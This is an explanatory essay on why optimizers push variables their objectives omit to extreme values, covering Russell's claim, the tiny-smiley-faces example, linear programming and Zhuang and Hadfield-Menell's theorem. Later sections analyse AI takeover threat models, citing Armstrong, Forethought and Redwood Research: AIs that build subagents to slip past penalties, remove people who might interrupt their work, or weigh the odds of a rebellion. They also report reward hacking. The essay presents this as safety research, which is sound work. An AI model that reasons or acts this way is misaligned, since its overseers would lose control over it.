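# Why optimizing many variables drives the unconstrained ones to extreme values

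## The claim and the argument built on it

Most goals that people give to a machine mention only a few features of the world, and a machine that searches hard for the best way to reach such a goal may change the other features too. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable" (Russell 2014). Russell likened this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

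The sentence comes from a debate on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's pieces. On 14 November 2014 the site published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that a quasi-religious mythology had grown up around AI and did more harm than the algorithms. In his view, a swarm of cheap killer drones would be the same problem whether teenagers or software directed it. The site's editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words, and Russell sent one. It has the same date as Lanier's talk but seems to have appeared a few days later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, responded to the debate on 18 November. Its response, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), mentions Russell's comment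 only in an update at the end.

Russell worried about machines making very good decisions, not about machines becoming conscious. By "good" he meant that the expected result scores high on the machine's own utility function. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the passage, which names two problems. The utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help with whatever task it has. The sentence about *n* variables comes directly after these problems and describes what can happen when the utility function leaves out something humans value.

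### What the words mean

An optimizer is any process that compares the states of the world it could bring about and picks one that scores high on a function called the objective. From the start, most AI research has involved building systems to optimize a fixed, known objective, an approach Russell (2022) calls the standard model in *If We Succeed*. The feasible set contains every state the optimizer could bring about, given its tools, materials and the laws of physics. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely the optimizer searches that set.

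A state of the world can be written as a list of numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and the objective as a function *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) that depends on only the first *k* of them. The other *n* − *k* variables are called unconstrained because the objective does not depend on them and no explicit rule holds them near their usual values. They still have physical limits.

The freedom this leaves is the slack, and an optimizer can use it to pursue its goal. (The "slack variables" of linear programming are something else.) MIRI's reply to the Edge debate gives an example. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why an intelligent machine would want to depose its masters, and MIRI answered that it would not need to want that. If the goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, the best plan turns all available resources into computation and removes whatever might interrupt it, including people. Only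 the number of digits counts toward the goal, so what happens to the land, the power stations and the people is slack.

A proxy is an objective that stands in for what people value. Designers use proxies because nobody can write down those values in full. A system could instead learn from examples, but examples usually fit more than one account of what people want. Each account that fits is a value hypothesis.

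A numbers game from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* shows how several value hypotheses can fit the same evidence. Arbital is an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, wrote many of its pages on AI alignment. In the game, someone has a kind of number in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. All seven answers fit "odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "prime numbers between 3 and 19". The number 9 fits the first two rules but not the third, and 9 multiplied by itself 999 times fits only "odd numbers". From here on, "disagreement" means the spread of the scores that different value hypotheses give to the same plan. By the same measure, the three rules have zero disagreement on the original seven numbers.

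### The tiny smiling faces

The standard illustration of Russell's point predates his statement of it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training fairly simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

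Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the page where Yudkowsky later set out the general problem, explains why the faces would be tiny. The objective counts smiles regardless of their size, and because matter is limited, making each face smaller leaves material for more of them. For illustration, a tonne of material makes a thousand smiling faces at a kilogram each, a million at a gram each, or a billion at a milligram each. Every reduction in size raises the score without any penalty, so the search ends at the smallest object that the system still classifies as a smile.

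Maximizing the number of smiles systematically selects tiny faces. The vagueness of the word "smile", which covers portraits, dolls and cartoons as well as happy people, explains only why tiny faces are among the options. Arbital rejects the reading that a machine given a vague instruction might just happen to pick the wrong kind of smile. A system that chose at random among all the things its classifier accepts as smiles would sometimes produce a doll and sometimes a portrait, in sizes that varied from one run to the next, whereas a system that maximizes the number of smiles arrives at the minimum size every time.

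The size of these faces is also extreme in two senses, and later steps of the argument depend on the distinction. First, it is at the edge of the feasible set, because no smaller object would pass as a smile. Second, it is far outside the range of sizes in the pictures the system learned from. A variable can be extreme in the second sense without being near a physical limit.

Hibbard was not persuaded. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognize human expressions better than we do and "will certainly not be fooled by" molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that a superintelligence can tell a molecule from a face, but it must also decide whether the molecule counts as a smile for the purposes of its goal, and it can't determine that from the training examples. He imagines a training set of three smiles and eight other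 items, including frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The system later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One way of sorting the new items puts the molecular faces with the smiles and another puts them with everything else, yet both fit the training set perfectly.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda that Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues at MIRI wrote in 2016, gives a more everyday version. It quotes Russell's sentence in full, then describes a system that is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 objects that are not screwdrivers. The operators want it to make a fairly average screwdriver. If tiny ones are cheaper and easier to produce, and the system's concept of a screwdriver does not exclude them, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers.

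### The four premises

In both cases, the optimizer ends up with an object that its training examples didn't cover.

1. An optimizer often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.
2. Many variables are missing, and the search pushes many of them at once. The plan that results is novel: it differs from the training data in the values of single variables, in the combination of several, or in both.
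3. The training data never varied those variables in that way, so they contain no evidence of how people would judge the result.
4. Value hypotheses that agree on the training data come apart on such plans and give them different scores.

Therefore the plans that an optimizer ranks highest tend to fall where its value hypotheses disagree.

In a system that learns its values, the objective in premise 1 is the value hypothesis the system has settled on. Suppose that hypothesis is "a smile is a smile-shaped surface", while the designers had in mind "a smile is what a happy person's face does". The two give identical scores on photographs of smiling and frowning people. On a billion milligram-sized faces, the first gives a billion and the second gives zero. A search guided by the first hypothesis moves toward the tiny faces, where the two scores differ enormously, although it does not select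 for that difference. The same thing happens in the numbers game with a single variable. A program that uses the rule "odd numbers" and has to name the largest number that fits will immediately go past 19, and the two rival rules exclude every odd number above 19.

Premise 1, including the word "often", comes from Russell. It describes a tendency, and Russell hedges again at the end by writing that the outcome "may" be undesirable if one of the neglected variables matters to people. Later authors proved that omitted variables fall to their minimum under certain conditions, which is a more definite claim than Russell's. Arbital's paraphrase is also stronger, because it adds the word "all" in claiming that an optimizer that maximizes one part of a solution tends to push "all unconstrained aspects" of it to extremes. Further down the same page, an example about a system that optimizes for human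 safety is stated without "tends", so that maximum safety "will drive human freedom to zero".

Russell's sentence applies to any objective, whether a programmer wrote it or a system learned it, and does not involve training data. Yudkowsky, the main source of premise 2, brings training data into the argument. His reasoning depends on what happens when the feasible set grows. Arbital's *Context disaster* returns to the system that maximizes smiles and considers what it would do as it became more capable. At first it can make people smile only by doing its work well and pleasing its users. Later it could administer heroin, stretch people's mouths into shape with steel fingers, make realistic models of smiling faces, or convert whole galaxies. The criterion stays the same, but its maximum moves from something the designers would welcome to something that would horrify them. *Conservative concept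 boundary* adds that a system with more options than it had in training can find an object that has the properties its concept singles out but is otherwise unlike the training cases. The "many at once" is partly Russell's, since his sentence refers to the remaining variables in the plural, but the sentence does not include the further step to a plan unlike the training data.

*Magical Categories* states premise 3 for a single case, in which the system never saw a molecular smiley face during training. Taylor and colleagues gave the premise a general form. The obvious way to get a machine to produce a screwdriver is to train a classifier on examples and then search for the object it accepts with the highest confidence. The classifier is reliable in that search only if its negative examples include the odd objects the search will turn up. Taylor and colleagues wrote that those objects are "often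 not represented well in the training set", so this premise, too, is only claimed to hold often.

The idea behind premise 4 also appears in *Magical Categories*, in the two ways of sorting the molecular faces. The 2016 agenda adds a working definition from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system chooses what to ask its teacher. Such a learner keeps a set of "plausible hypotheses", for instance all those that assigned a high enough probability to the training data. Some ambiguity remains as long as the set has more than one member, and a new label from a human can remove it only if the hypotheses give different answers for the labeled item. The agenda's running example is a tank classifier that may have learned to detect brightness. When the system is learning what people want, the members of the set are value hypotheses, as defined above.

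Another of Yudkowsky's Arbital pages, *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, connects the two halves of the argument, Russell's about optimization and the later one about learning. It discusses how a system might notice that its examples fit more than one concept, and expresses the hope that a good method for this "would help catch edge instantiations". Taylor and colleagues make a similar connection. They suggest that one could keep a system away from freakish screwdrivers by restricting it to objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, and that methods for spotting ambiguity might show which objects those are. Both suggestions assume that the strange, high-scoring cases are largely the same ones on which the hypotheses disagree. The four premises are meant to explain why that would be so.

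## Why an omitted variable is pushed and not left alone

An optimizer moves variables that its objective omits because the feasible set ties them to the variables the objective includes. Budgets, physical laws and methods of production limit which combinations of values are possible, so changing an omitted variable can make room for a better value of an included one. The change can raise the score only indirectly, since the objective does not depend on the omitted variable. If optimizers left such variables alone, Premise 1 would be false.

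How an optimizer treats an omitted variable depends on how that variable is related to the ones in the objective. If they compete for time, money, matter or another shared resource, the optimizer lowers the omitted variable, which is why the smiling faces shrank. If the omitted variable serves as a means, the optimizer raises it, as in MIRI's example, where more computers yield more digits of pi. If the variable has no effect on anything the objective mentions, nothing pushes it, and its final value depends on chance or on how the optimizer chooses among equally good solutions.

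Economists who model workers with several tasks draw a similar distinction, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

### A factory that maximizes output

Suppose an optimizer runs a factory and its objective is the daily output *q*, in tonnes. Staff rest for *r* hours a day, anywhere from 0 to 24, and the heating keeps the hall at *h* degrees Celsius, anywhere from 0 to 40. Output follows the formula

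*q* = 24 − *r* + 0.5*h*.

The colour of the walls does not appear in the formula. The factory usually runs with 8 hours of rest at 20 degrees and makes 26 tonnes.

Each hour of rest reduces output by a tonne and each degree of heat adds half a tonne, at every setting. The best plan is therefore *r* = 0 and *h* = 40, which gives *q* = 44 whatever colour the walls are. Neither rest nor heat appears in the objective, but both end at a limit because rest takes up time staff could spend producing and heat is used in production. A real crew couldn't work this way for long, but the formula doesn't include exhaustion.

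Now suppose that heat helps less and less as the hall gets warmer, so that it adds *h* − *h*²/60 tonnes instead of 0.5*h*. An extra degree then adds 1 − *h*/30 tonnes, which is positive below 30 degrees, zero at 30 and negative above. The best plan is *r* = 0 and *h* = 30, with an output of 39 tonnes. The heat is extreme only in being outside the range seen before, since it is far from the usual 20 degrees but still 10 degrees below its upper limit. Rest is still extreme in both senses, because it is at its limit and outside its previous range.

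With no rest, the factory would make about 37.3 tonnes at 20 degrees, so the extra 10 degrees add less than 1.7 tonnes. Whether an optimizer produces such a small gain depends on how strongly it optimizes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this, the Boltzmann optimizer. It starts with a probability for every state, multiplies each by *e* to the power *kg*, where *g* is the state's score and *k* is the optimizing power, and rescales the results to add up to one. If every whole degree from 0 to 40 starts out equally likely, then a hall at 30 degrees becomes about 5 times as likely as one at 20 when *k* = 1, and about 17 million times as likely when *k* = 10.

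The wall colour behaves differently. If it starts out independent of rest and heat, every colour gets the same multiplier, so the colour keeps its original probabilities at every value of *k*. This is what it means for an irrelevant variable to be left to chance. Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also allows one that jumps straight to a single best state. Such an optimizer has to pick some colour, and the choice is arbitrary.

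### Why linear problems end at corners

The first version of the factory is a linear program, meaning that its objective and limits are all linear. Its feasible settings form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, which in this case is a rectangle. Each corner pairs the least or most rest with the least or most heat.

A linear objective over a polytope always has an optimum at a corner. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and because the objective is linear, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the objective is at least as high at some corner as at that point.

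For example, the factory's usual setting of eight hours of rest at 20 degrees is a weighted average of four corners, with weight ⅓ on each of the two corners without rest and ⅙ on each of the two with 24 hours of rest. The corners without rest produce 24 tonnes when cold and 44 when hot, and the corners with full rest produce 0 when cold and 20 when hot. The weighted average is 8 + 14⅔ + 0 + 3⅓ = 26 tonnes, which equals the usual output. The hot corner without rest produces 18 tonnes more.

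If two corners tie, every point on the line between them ties as well. Suppose we add wall colour as a third variable, from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the rectangle becomes a box. Every plan on the edge where *r* = 0 and *h* = 40 gives 44 tonnes, whatever the colour. The simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner, would return black or white. An algorithm that approaches the optimum through the inside of the box would typically return a grey. So an omitted variable can end at a limit because of the choice of algorithm, even when nothing pushes it there.

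A corner of the feasible set need not put every variable at its own limit. *Convex and Linear Optimization*, a set of university lecture notes, has an example that amounts to maximizing *x*₁ + *x*₂ for non-negative values with *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 6 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 3. The best point is the corner where *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 1, even though *x*₂ can take any value from 0 to 3.

The oldest applied problem in the field gives an example of such a corner. *Optimized Diet*, a section of a linear programming textbook, describes a restaurant that must add enough vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre to each dish at the lowest cost, using carrots, white cabbage and pickled cucumbers from its cellar. The cheapest solution costs 7 cents and consists of 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. The amount of cucumber is so large because the cucumbers were nearly worthless, which made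 them the cheapest source of fibre, and the program doesn't account for taste. *Optimized Diet* expresses doubt that the dish would pass another inspection.

Larger problems leave more variables at zero. The first big test of the simplex method, in 1947, was a search for the cheapest adequate diet, with 77 foods as variables and 9 constraints. A problem of this kind always has an optimal corner with no more non-zero foods than constraints, so at least 68 of the 77 foods can be left out. According to a story in the textbook that may not be true, George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method, later tried to optimize his own diet by computer. The solution included several litres of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the input, and the next solution included about 200 bouillon cubes a day.

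An objective with increasing returns, such as a factory in which each extra degree adds more than the last, also reaches its maximum at a corner. With diminishing returns, the maximum can lie between the limits, as in the second version of the factory.

### The marginal worth of a variable that the objective leaves out

A single formula covers all three kinds of omitted variable, with or without curvature. Write the ties between the variables as one constraint, *c*(*x*) ≤ 0, and give each variable a lower and an upper limit. For the factory, the constraint is

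*c* = *q* + *r* − 0.5*h* − 24 ≤ 0,

which rules out more output than the rest and heat allow. The objective is *q* alone.

The first-order conditions for such problems are named after William Karush, who derived them in his 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who published them in 1951. The conditions assign the constraint a number *p*, the rate at which the best score rises as the constraint is loosened. In the factory *p* = 1, because one more unit of room allows one more tonne. The marginal worth of an omitted variable is then −*p* times the change in *c* per unit of that variable. At an optimum, a variable with positive marginal worth must be at its upper limit and one with negative marginal worth at its lower limit, so a variable can be strictly between its limits only if its marginal worth there is zero.

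| Omitted variable | Change in *c* per extra unit | Marginal worth | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | −1 | 0, the lower limit |
| Heat, first version | −0.5 | 0.5 | 40, the upper limit |
| Heat, second version | *h*/30 − 1 | 1 − *h*/30 | 30, between the limits |
| Wall colour | 0 | 0 | any |

The usual 20 degrees would still be optimal only if extra heat stopped improving the objective at exactly 20, and nothing in the objective makes that likely. The people who chose 20 degrees weighed comfort and fuel bills as well as output, and without those considerations the best temperature is generally different. A variable that matters as a means therefore tends to move away from its usual value, even when it doesn't reach a limit.

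The push disappears when the constraint is loose at the optimum, because the price *p* is then zero, and so is the marginal worth of every omitted variable. *Convex and Linear Optimization* makes the same point in economic terms, noting that a raw material has a non-zero price only if it is scarce, meaning that having more of it would increase profit. An optimizer that has more of everything than it can use gains nothing by cutting into the staff's rest.

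In the first version of the factory, raising the temperature limit from 40 to 41 degrees would add 0.5 tonnes of output, for a total of 44.5. An optimizer that can change its equipment therefore has an incentive to raise the limit, and a rule that someone adds by hand creates the same incentive. In an example from Arbital, an owner wants a machine to fill a cauldron, foresees that it might flood the workplace, and forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine stays within the limit but builds other machines, which flood the workplace.

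The conditions apply only to smooth problems that meet some mild regularity requirements, which linear constraints always do. They are necessary but not sufficient, so a point can satisfy them without being a maximum. For example, if heat added *h*²/80 tonnes, its marginal worth would be zero at 0 degrees, even though 0 degrees would be the worst setting and 40 the best.

So far the optimizer has given rest no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an AI agent that partly shares the aims of the people it works for. It divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, where λ is between 0 and 1. The agent still gives an unmeasured dimension 1 − λ of the weight that people give it. Wang and Huang prove that the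 agent never puts more effort into such a dimension than people would want, and in general puts in less.

Whether the effort falls all the way to zero depends on λ and on how valuable the first bit of effort is. Suppose an agent divides 8 hours between two equally important dimensions, only one of which is measured, and quality on each is the logarithm of one plus the hours spent on it. People would want 4 hours on each. If the evaluation gives the measured dimension its true weight and λ is 0.5, the agent spends 5 hours and 40 minutes on the measured dimension and 2 hours and 20 minutes on the other. If λ is 0.9, it spends all 8 hours on the measured one. If the first minute of effort instead had unlimited marginal value, every dimension with any weight would receive some effort. A variable that the objective omits entirely has no weight, so it could still receive none.

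### The theorem and its exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the competition for resources into a theorem. In their model a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, with *J* less than *L*. The other attributes are "unmentioned". Their Theorem 1 rests on these assumptions:

- A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost *C* is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. Each attribute *i* also has a lowest possible value, *b*ᵢ.
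- The proxy is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute it mentions.
- The robot changes the state over time, always through feasible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows.
- The state converges to some final state *s*\*.

Under these assumptions, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in *s*\*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some unmentioned attribute *k* were above its lowest value, *b*ₖ, in the final state. Lowering it by a small amount ε that keeps it above *b*ₖ would bring the cost strictly below zero, because the cost rises with every attribute, and would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on *k*. Since the cost is continuous, there would then be room to raise some mentioned attribute by a small amount δ without breaking the constraint, which would raise the proxy. But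 the proxy is continuous and had approached its highest feasible value, so no feasible state can score higher than the final state. Therefore *k* must be at its lowest value in the final state.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes. People value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. When beauty is 3, happiness can be at most 3.58. Lowering beauty to 2 raises that maximum to 4.00, lowering it to 1 raises it to 4.17, and lowering it to 0 raises it to 4.25. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but a complete optimizer does it because the proxy still rises. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so an attribute the proxy omits is driven to its minimum even when the proxy gains very little in return.

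Neth also points out that the proof depends only on the proxy and the cost, not on what people really value. It therefore covers a proxy that merely correlates with the real aim. Suppose people care only about *x*, and a designer uses *y* as the proxy because the two have usually gone together. If *x* and *y* draw on the same resources, maximizing *y* drives *x* to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

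The conclusion describes the attributes' final values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". To show that people end up worse off, they need a second theorem with further conditions.

### What fails without each assumption

Where Russell's sentence has "often" and "extreme values", the theorem has "always" and "lowest". The assumptions account for the difference.

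The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that increasing any attribute uses resources. This excludes heat in the first version of the factory, where heat loosens the constraint and the optimizer therefore raises it to the maximum. Redefining the attribute sometimes solves the problem. Coolness, defined as 40 − *h*, reduces output in that version, and the theorem correctly implies that it will fall to its lowest value. Redefinition doesn't help in the second version, because heat loosens the constraint below 30 degrees and tightens it above. Neither heat nor coolness uses resources over the whole range, and the best setting lies between the limits. The theorem also doesn't cover wall colour, because changing it frees nothing that the robot could use elsewhere.

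Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a system that recommends content, meets this assumption only if no attribute can fall below zero. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The cost is the sum of their squares, minus 100, and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can be negative, the best state for the proxy has about 7.07 of each attribute it includes and none of the other two, as the theorem requires. But the square of an attribute rises with the attribute only when the attribute is positive. If well-being could fall to −10, lowering it that far would add as much to the cost as raising it to 10, so the proxy's best state would still leave it at zero, well above its minimum.

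The assumption that cost rises with every attribute also implies that any attribute can fall to its minimum on its own without making the state infeasible. But real attributes are often linked. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning effort that improves both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer. An evaluation that measures only accuracy then indirectly rewards some coherence, and an optimizer can't remove that coherence without losing accuracy. Wang and Huang expect such "free-riding" to weaken the distortion without removing it, since some unmeasured dimensions will be only imperfectly tied to the measured ones. Still, the link may be tight enough to keep a particular omitted variable near its usual value. How often this happens is an empirical question whose answer can't be derived from the theorem, which is probably the best reason to keep Russell's "often".

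Continuity matters because the exchange works in small steps. Suppose the factory can sell its output only in full batches of 10 tonnes. It can make at most four batches, and at 40 degrees it can do so with anywhere from 0 to 4 hours of rest. Cutting those hours doesn't increase sales, because the freed time is too short to complete a fifth batch, so whether the staff get them depends on how the optimizer breaks ties.

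Convergence can fail if increasing a mentioned attribute uses so little of the shared resource that the attribute can grow forever. Let the proxy be *x*, let neither attribute fall below zero, and let the constraint be *x*/(1 + *x*) + *y* ≤ 2. The first term stays below 1 however large *x* becomes, so the robot can increase *x* forever while the unmentioned *y* stays at 1. It never reaches a final state, and nothing forces *y* down. This is another form of the case in which a resource is not scarce. If the feasible set is bounded, however, convergence is not essential. The robot may wander forever among states that tie for the highest score, but the exchange argument applies to each of them. As long as the proxy keeps approaching its maximum, the unmentioned attributes still approach their minimum.

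Even when the process converges, the theorem describes only where it ends. Neth stresses that it doesn't show how fast the unmentioned attributes fall, and that an optimizer may not have enough control to bring them to their minimum because other forces also act on the world. Along the way, the losses can be smaller or larger than the exchange argument suggests. A weak optimizer that stops early may leave most of the beauty in Neth's example intact. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, and nothing in their basic model prevents it from cutting an unmentioned attribute drastically for a tiny rise in the proxy. They later rule out such waste by assuming that the robot is efficient. An efficient recommender can still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

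The theorem also assumes that the attribute is missing from the proxy, but optimization can drive an attribute to its minimum even when the proxy includes it. Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the proxy is *a* + 2*b*. If the two attributes share a fixed budget, *a* + *b* ≤ 10, the proxy is highest at *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, so *a* falls to its minimum even though the proxy increases with *a*. If the limit is curved, *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, the proxy's best state keeps some of both, with about 4.5 of *a* and 8.9 of *b*. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that counts both meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both counts are highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove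 that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

The remaining assumption is that the proxy always rises with the attributes it mentions. The exchange argument requires only that, in the final state, increasing at least one mentioned attribute would still raise the score. An objective with a target may not meet even this weaker condition. If the factory gets full marks for 30 tonnes and no extra marks for more, it can reach the top score at the usual 20 degrees with 4 hours of rest, and cutting rest further would not improve the score.

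## Whether a target or a "good enough" rule stops the push

An objective that asks for an ordinary amount seems to give an optimizer no reason to do anything extraordinary. The factory that gets full marks for 30 tonnes can stop there and let its staff rest. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, sets out this objection in *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* before answering it. In Armstrong's example, an AI that builds widgets can choose among five policies:

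| Policy | Widgets |
|---|---|
| Build widgets the conventional way | 10 |
| Build them efficiently | 15 |
| Introduce innovative methods | 30 |
| Dominate the world's widget industry | 10,000 |
| Take over the world and optimize the universe for widgets | 10⁶⁰ |

An AI that maximizes widgets takes over the world. One that aims for 10,000 isn't much safer, because making such an unusual number of widgets still requires an unusual degree of control. But an AI that aims for 15, or for anything from 20 to 30, might do its job without seeking such control.

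The objection is strongest when an ordinary plan hits the target exactly, because no plan can then score higher and the exchange argument fails. A modest target also leaves room for other things. In Neth's example, where happiness and beauty share a budget, requiring a happiness of 3 allows up to 3.58 of beauty, while requiring 4.2 allows at most 0.70.

Thresholds also have some practical support. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) scores the harmlessness of a language model's responses from −36 to 0, and argues that a response above about −12 is usually good enough for people, so a system doesn't need to look for the highest score. However, a system writing a single response has little chance to secure its score by changing the world around it.

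### A target also rewards certainty

Armstrong's answer starts from the fact that the world is not static. Random events raise and lower production, so the AI chooses between probability distributions over the number of widgets, *v*. Suppose its utility is −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Multiplying out the square gives an expected utility of

−E[*v*²] + 30E[*v*] − 225.

The variance of *v* is E[*v*²] − (E[*v*])². Substituting var(*v*) + (E[*v*])² for E[*v*²] turns the expression into

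−var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)².

The last term is zero for every policy that makes 15 widgets on average, but the AI can still raise its expected utility by making production more predictable. The best possible variance is zero, which is a highly unusual value.

For example, suppose the efficient policy makes 13 widgets a quarter of the time, 15 half the time and 17 a quarter of the time. Its variance is 2, so its expected utility is −2. With spare machines and a second supplier, the AI misses by one widget only 10% of the time, equally often in each direction, and the expected utility rises to −0.1. If it also controls its suppliers and removes anyone who might interrupt the work, it misses by one widget 0.1% of the time, and the expected utility rises to −0.001. All three policies average 15 widgets. A policy that always makes 16 widgets never hits the target, but its expected utility is −1,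 which is higher than the efficient policy's.

The number of widgets stays ordinary, but the AI pushes its variance to an extreme low, and can use the spare capacity, the suppliers and the people nearby to do so. Armstrong notes that this doesn't depend on the square in the utility function, because if a utility function has its only peak at 15, any uncertainty about *v* puts the expected utility below that peak. A commenter on the post adds that almost any goal gives a capable AI some reason to reduce variance, because a rival with different goals might take over the world.

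A target range weakens the argument. If every number from 20 to 30 gets the same top score, the AI gains only by reducing the chance of leaving that range. That chance is rarely zero, and Yudkowsky's reply to the objection depends on this.

### The last tenth of a percent

Arbital also considers a version of the cauldron example in which the machine's utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Water beyond four buckets adds no utility. But the machine calculates that it could raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling it, in case one breaks down or somebody removes water. It builds them because this raises its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999.

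Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of a machine that must paint one car pink. It states that if every plan can be improved by using one more erg of energy, preferring better plans is enough to make a machine use up all the energy in the universe. This holds however small the improvements are, because the condition depends only on how the plans rank.

The size of these gains matters once effort itself lowers utility. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to expected utility, the next such step adds 0.00009, and reaching 100% would add only 0.001 in total. Suppose each extra helper divides the chance of failure by ten but lowers utility by 0.0005. The first helper is then worth building and the second is not. A tenth would be worth building only if it lowered utility by less than about 10⁻¹², so even a tiny penalty per helper soon stops the process.

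Such a penalty has to cover everything the designers want the machine to use sparingly. In the comments on Armstrong's *unoptimised vs antioptimised* (2015), one reader proposes penalizing an AI for the processor cycles it uses, and another replies that it could use a few cycles to build subagents without that restriction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a very lazy person who could save effort by creating a hard-working servant.

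Yudkowsky and Soares also consider training an AI with penalties for doing too much. They predict that this would change the AI only superficially, and that the change would not last as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that planning that keeps pushing toward a goal seems to them simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and then stops. They may be right, but this is a judgment about how minds work, and they don't offer an experiment that tests it.

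### When taking control is the riskier plan

In the examples so far, the extreme plans have nearly always worked. A real attempt to take control can fail, which adds to the variance that the AI is trying to reduce. Suppose the widget AI always makes exactly 15 widgets after a successful takeover, but its owners shut it down after a failed one and it makes none. Success then has a utility of 0 and failure a utility of −225. The AI would prefer a takeover to the efficient policy, which has a utility of −2, only if the chance of success were above 99.1%. To prefer it to the policy that adds spare machines, which has a utility of −0.1, the AI would need a chance above 99.96%. A takeover therefore needs a higher chance of success when the ordinary plan works better.

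This is a much stronger reply to Armstrong than pointing out that the gains are small, but it doesn't cover every way of reducing variance. Buying spare machines carries almost no risk, so an AI could still accumulate far more capacity than it needs for its job, as long as nobody objected.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) answers the variance argument in the case where utility levels off instead of peaking at a target. In its example, an AI that wants paperclips has utility 1 − *e*^(−0.01*p*) for *p* paperclips. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining 1,000 extra paperclips, or cooperate, with a 51% chance that people pay it as promised. If there are no other risks, it cooperates when the payment buys more than 392.95 paperclips.

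Forethought then adds random disturbances to every outcome except a successful rebellion, so the AI can be certain of its outcome only if it takes control. A payment that buys just over 393.18 paperclips is enough, however large the disturbances are. The increase is so small because rebellion fails half the time, and a failed rebellion leaves the AI exposed to the same disturbances. The result holds only if payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Forethought accepts that this won't be true for an AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning.

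Alex Mallen makes a similar comparison in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Some AIs may have unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy, such as a high score on the current task. If developers give such an AI 99% of what it could hope for, and it is 95% confident they will continue, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 94%. Mallen lists three ways this can fail: the AI also has wants that take a lot of resources to satisfy, it is very confident that a takeover would succeed, or it doesn't trust the developers.

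Yudkowsky and Soares think the first of these is likely. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of their supplement, they argue that an AI with many goals will prefer to use all remaining resources if there is even one goal that it can't fully satisfy or is never certain it has achieved. But that preference doesn't make every risk worth taking. If the AI already gets most of what it wants, the probability of failure still matters.

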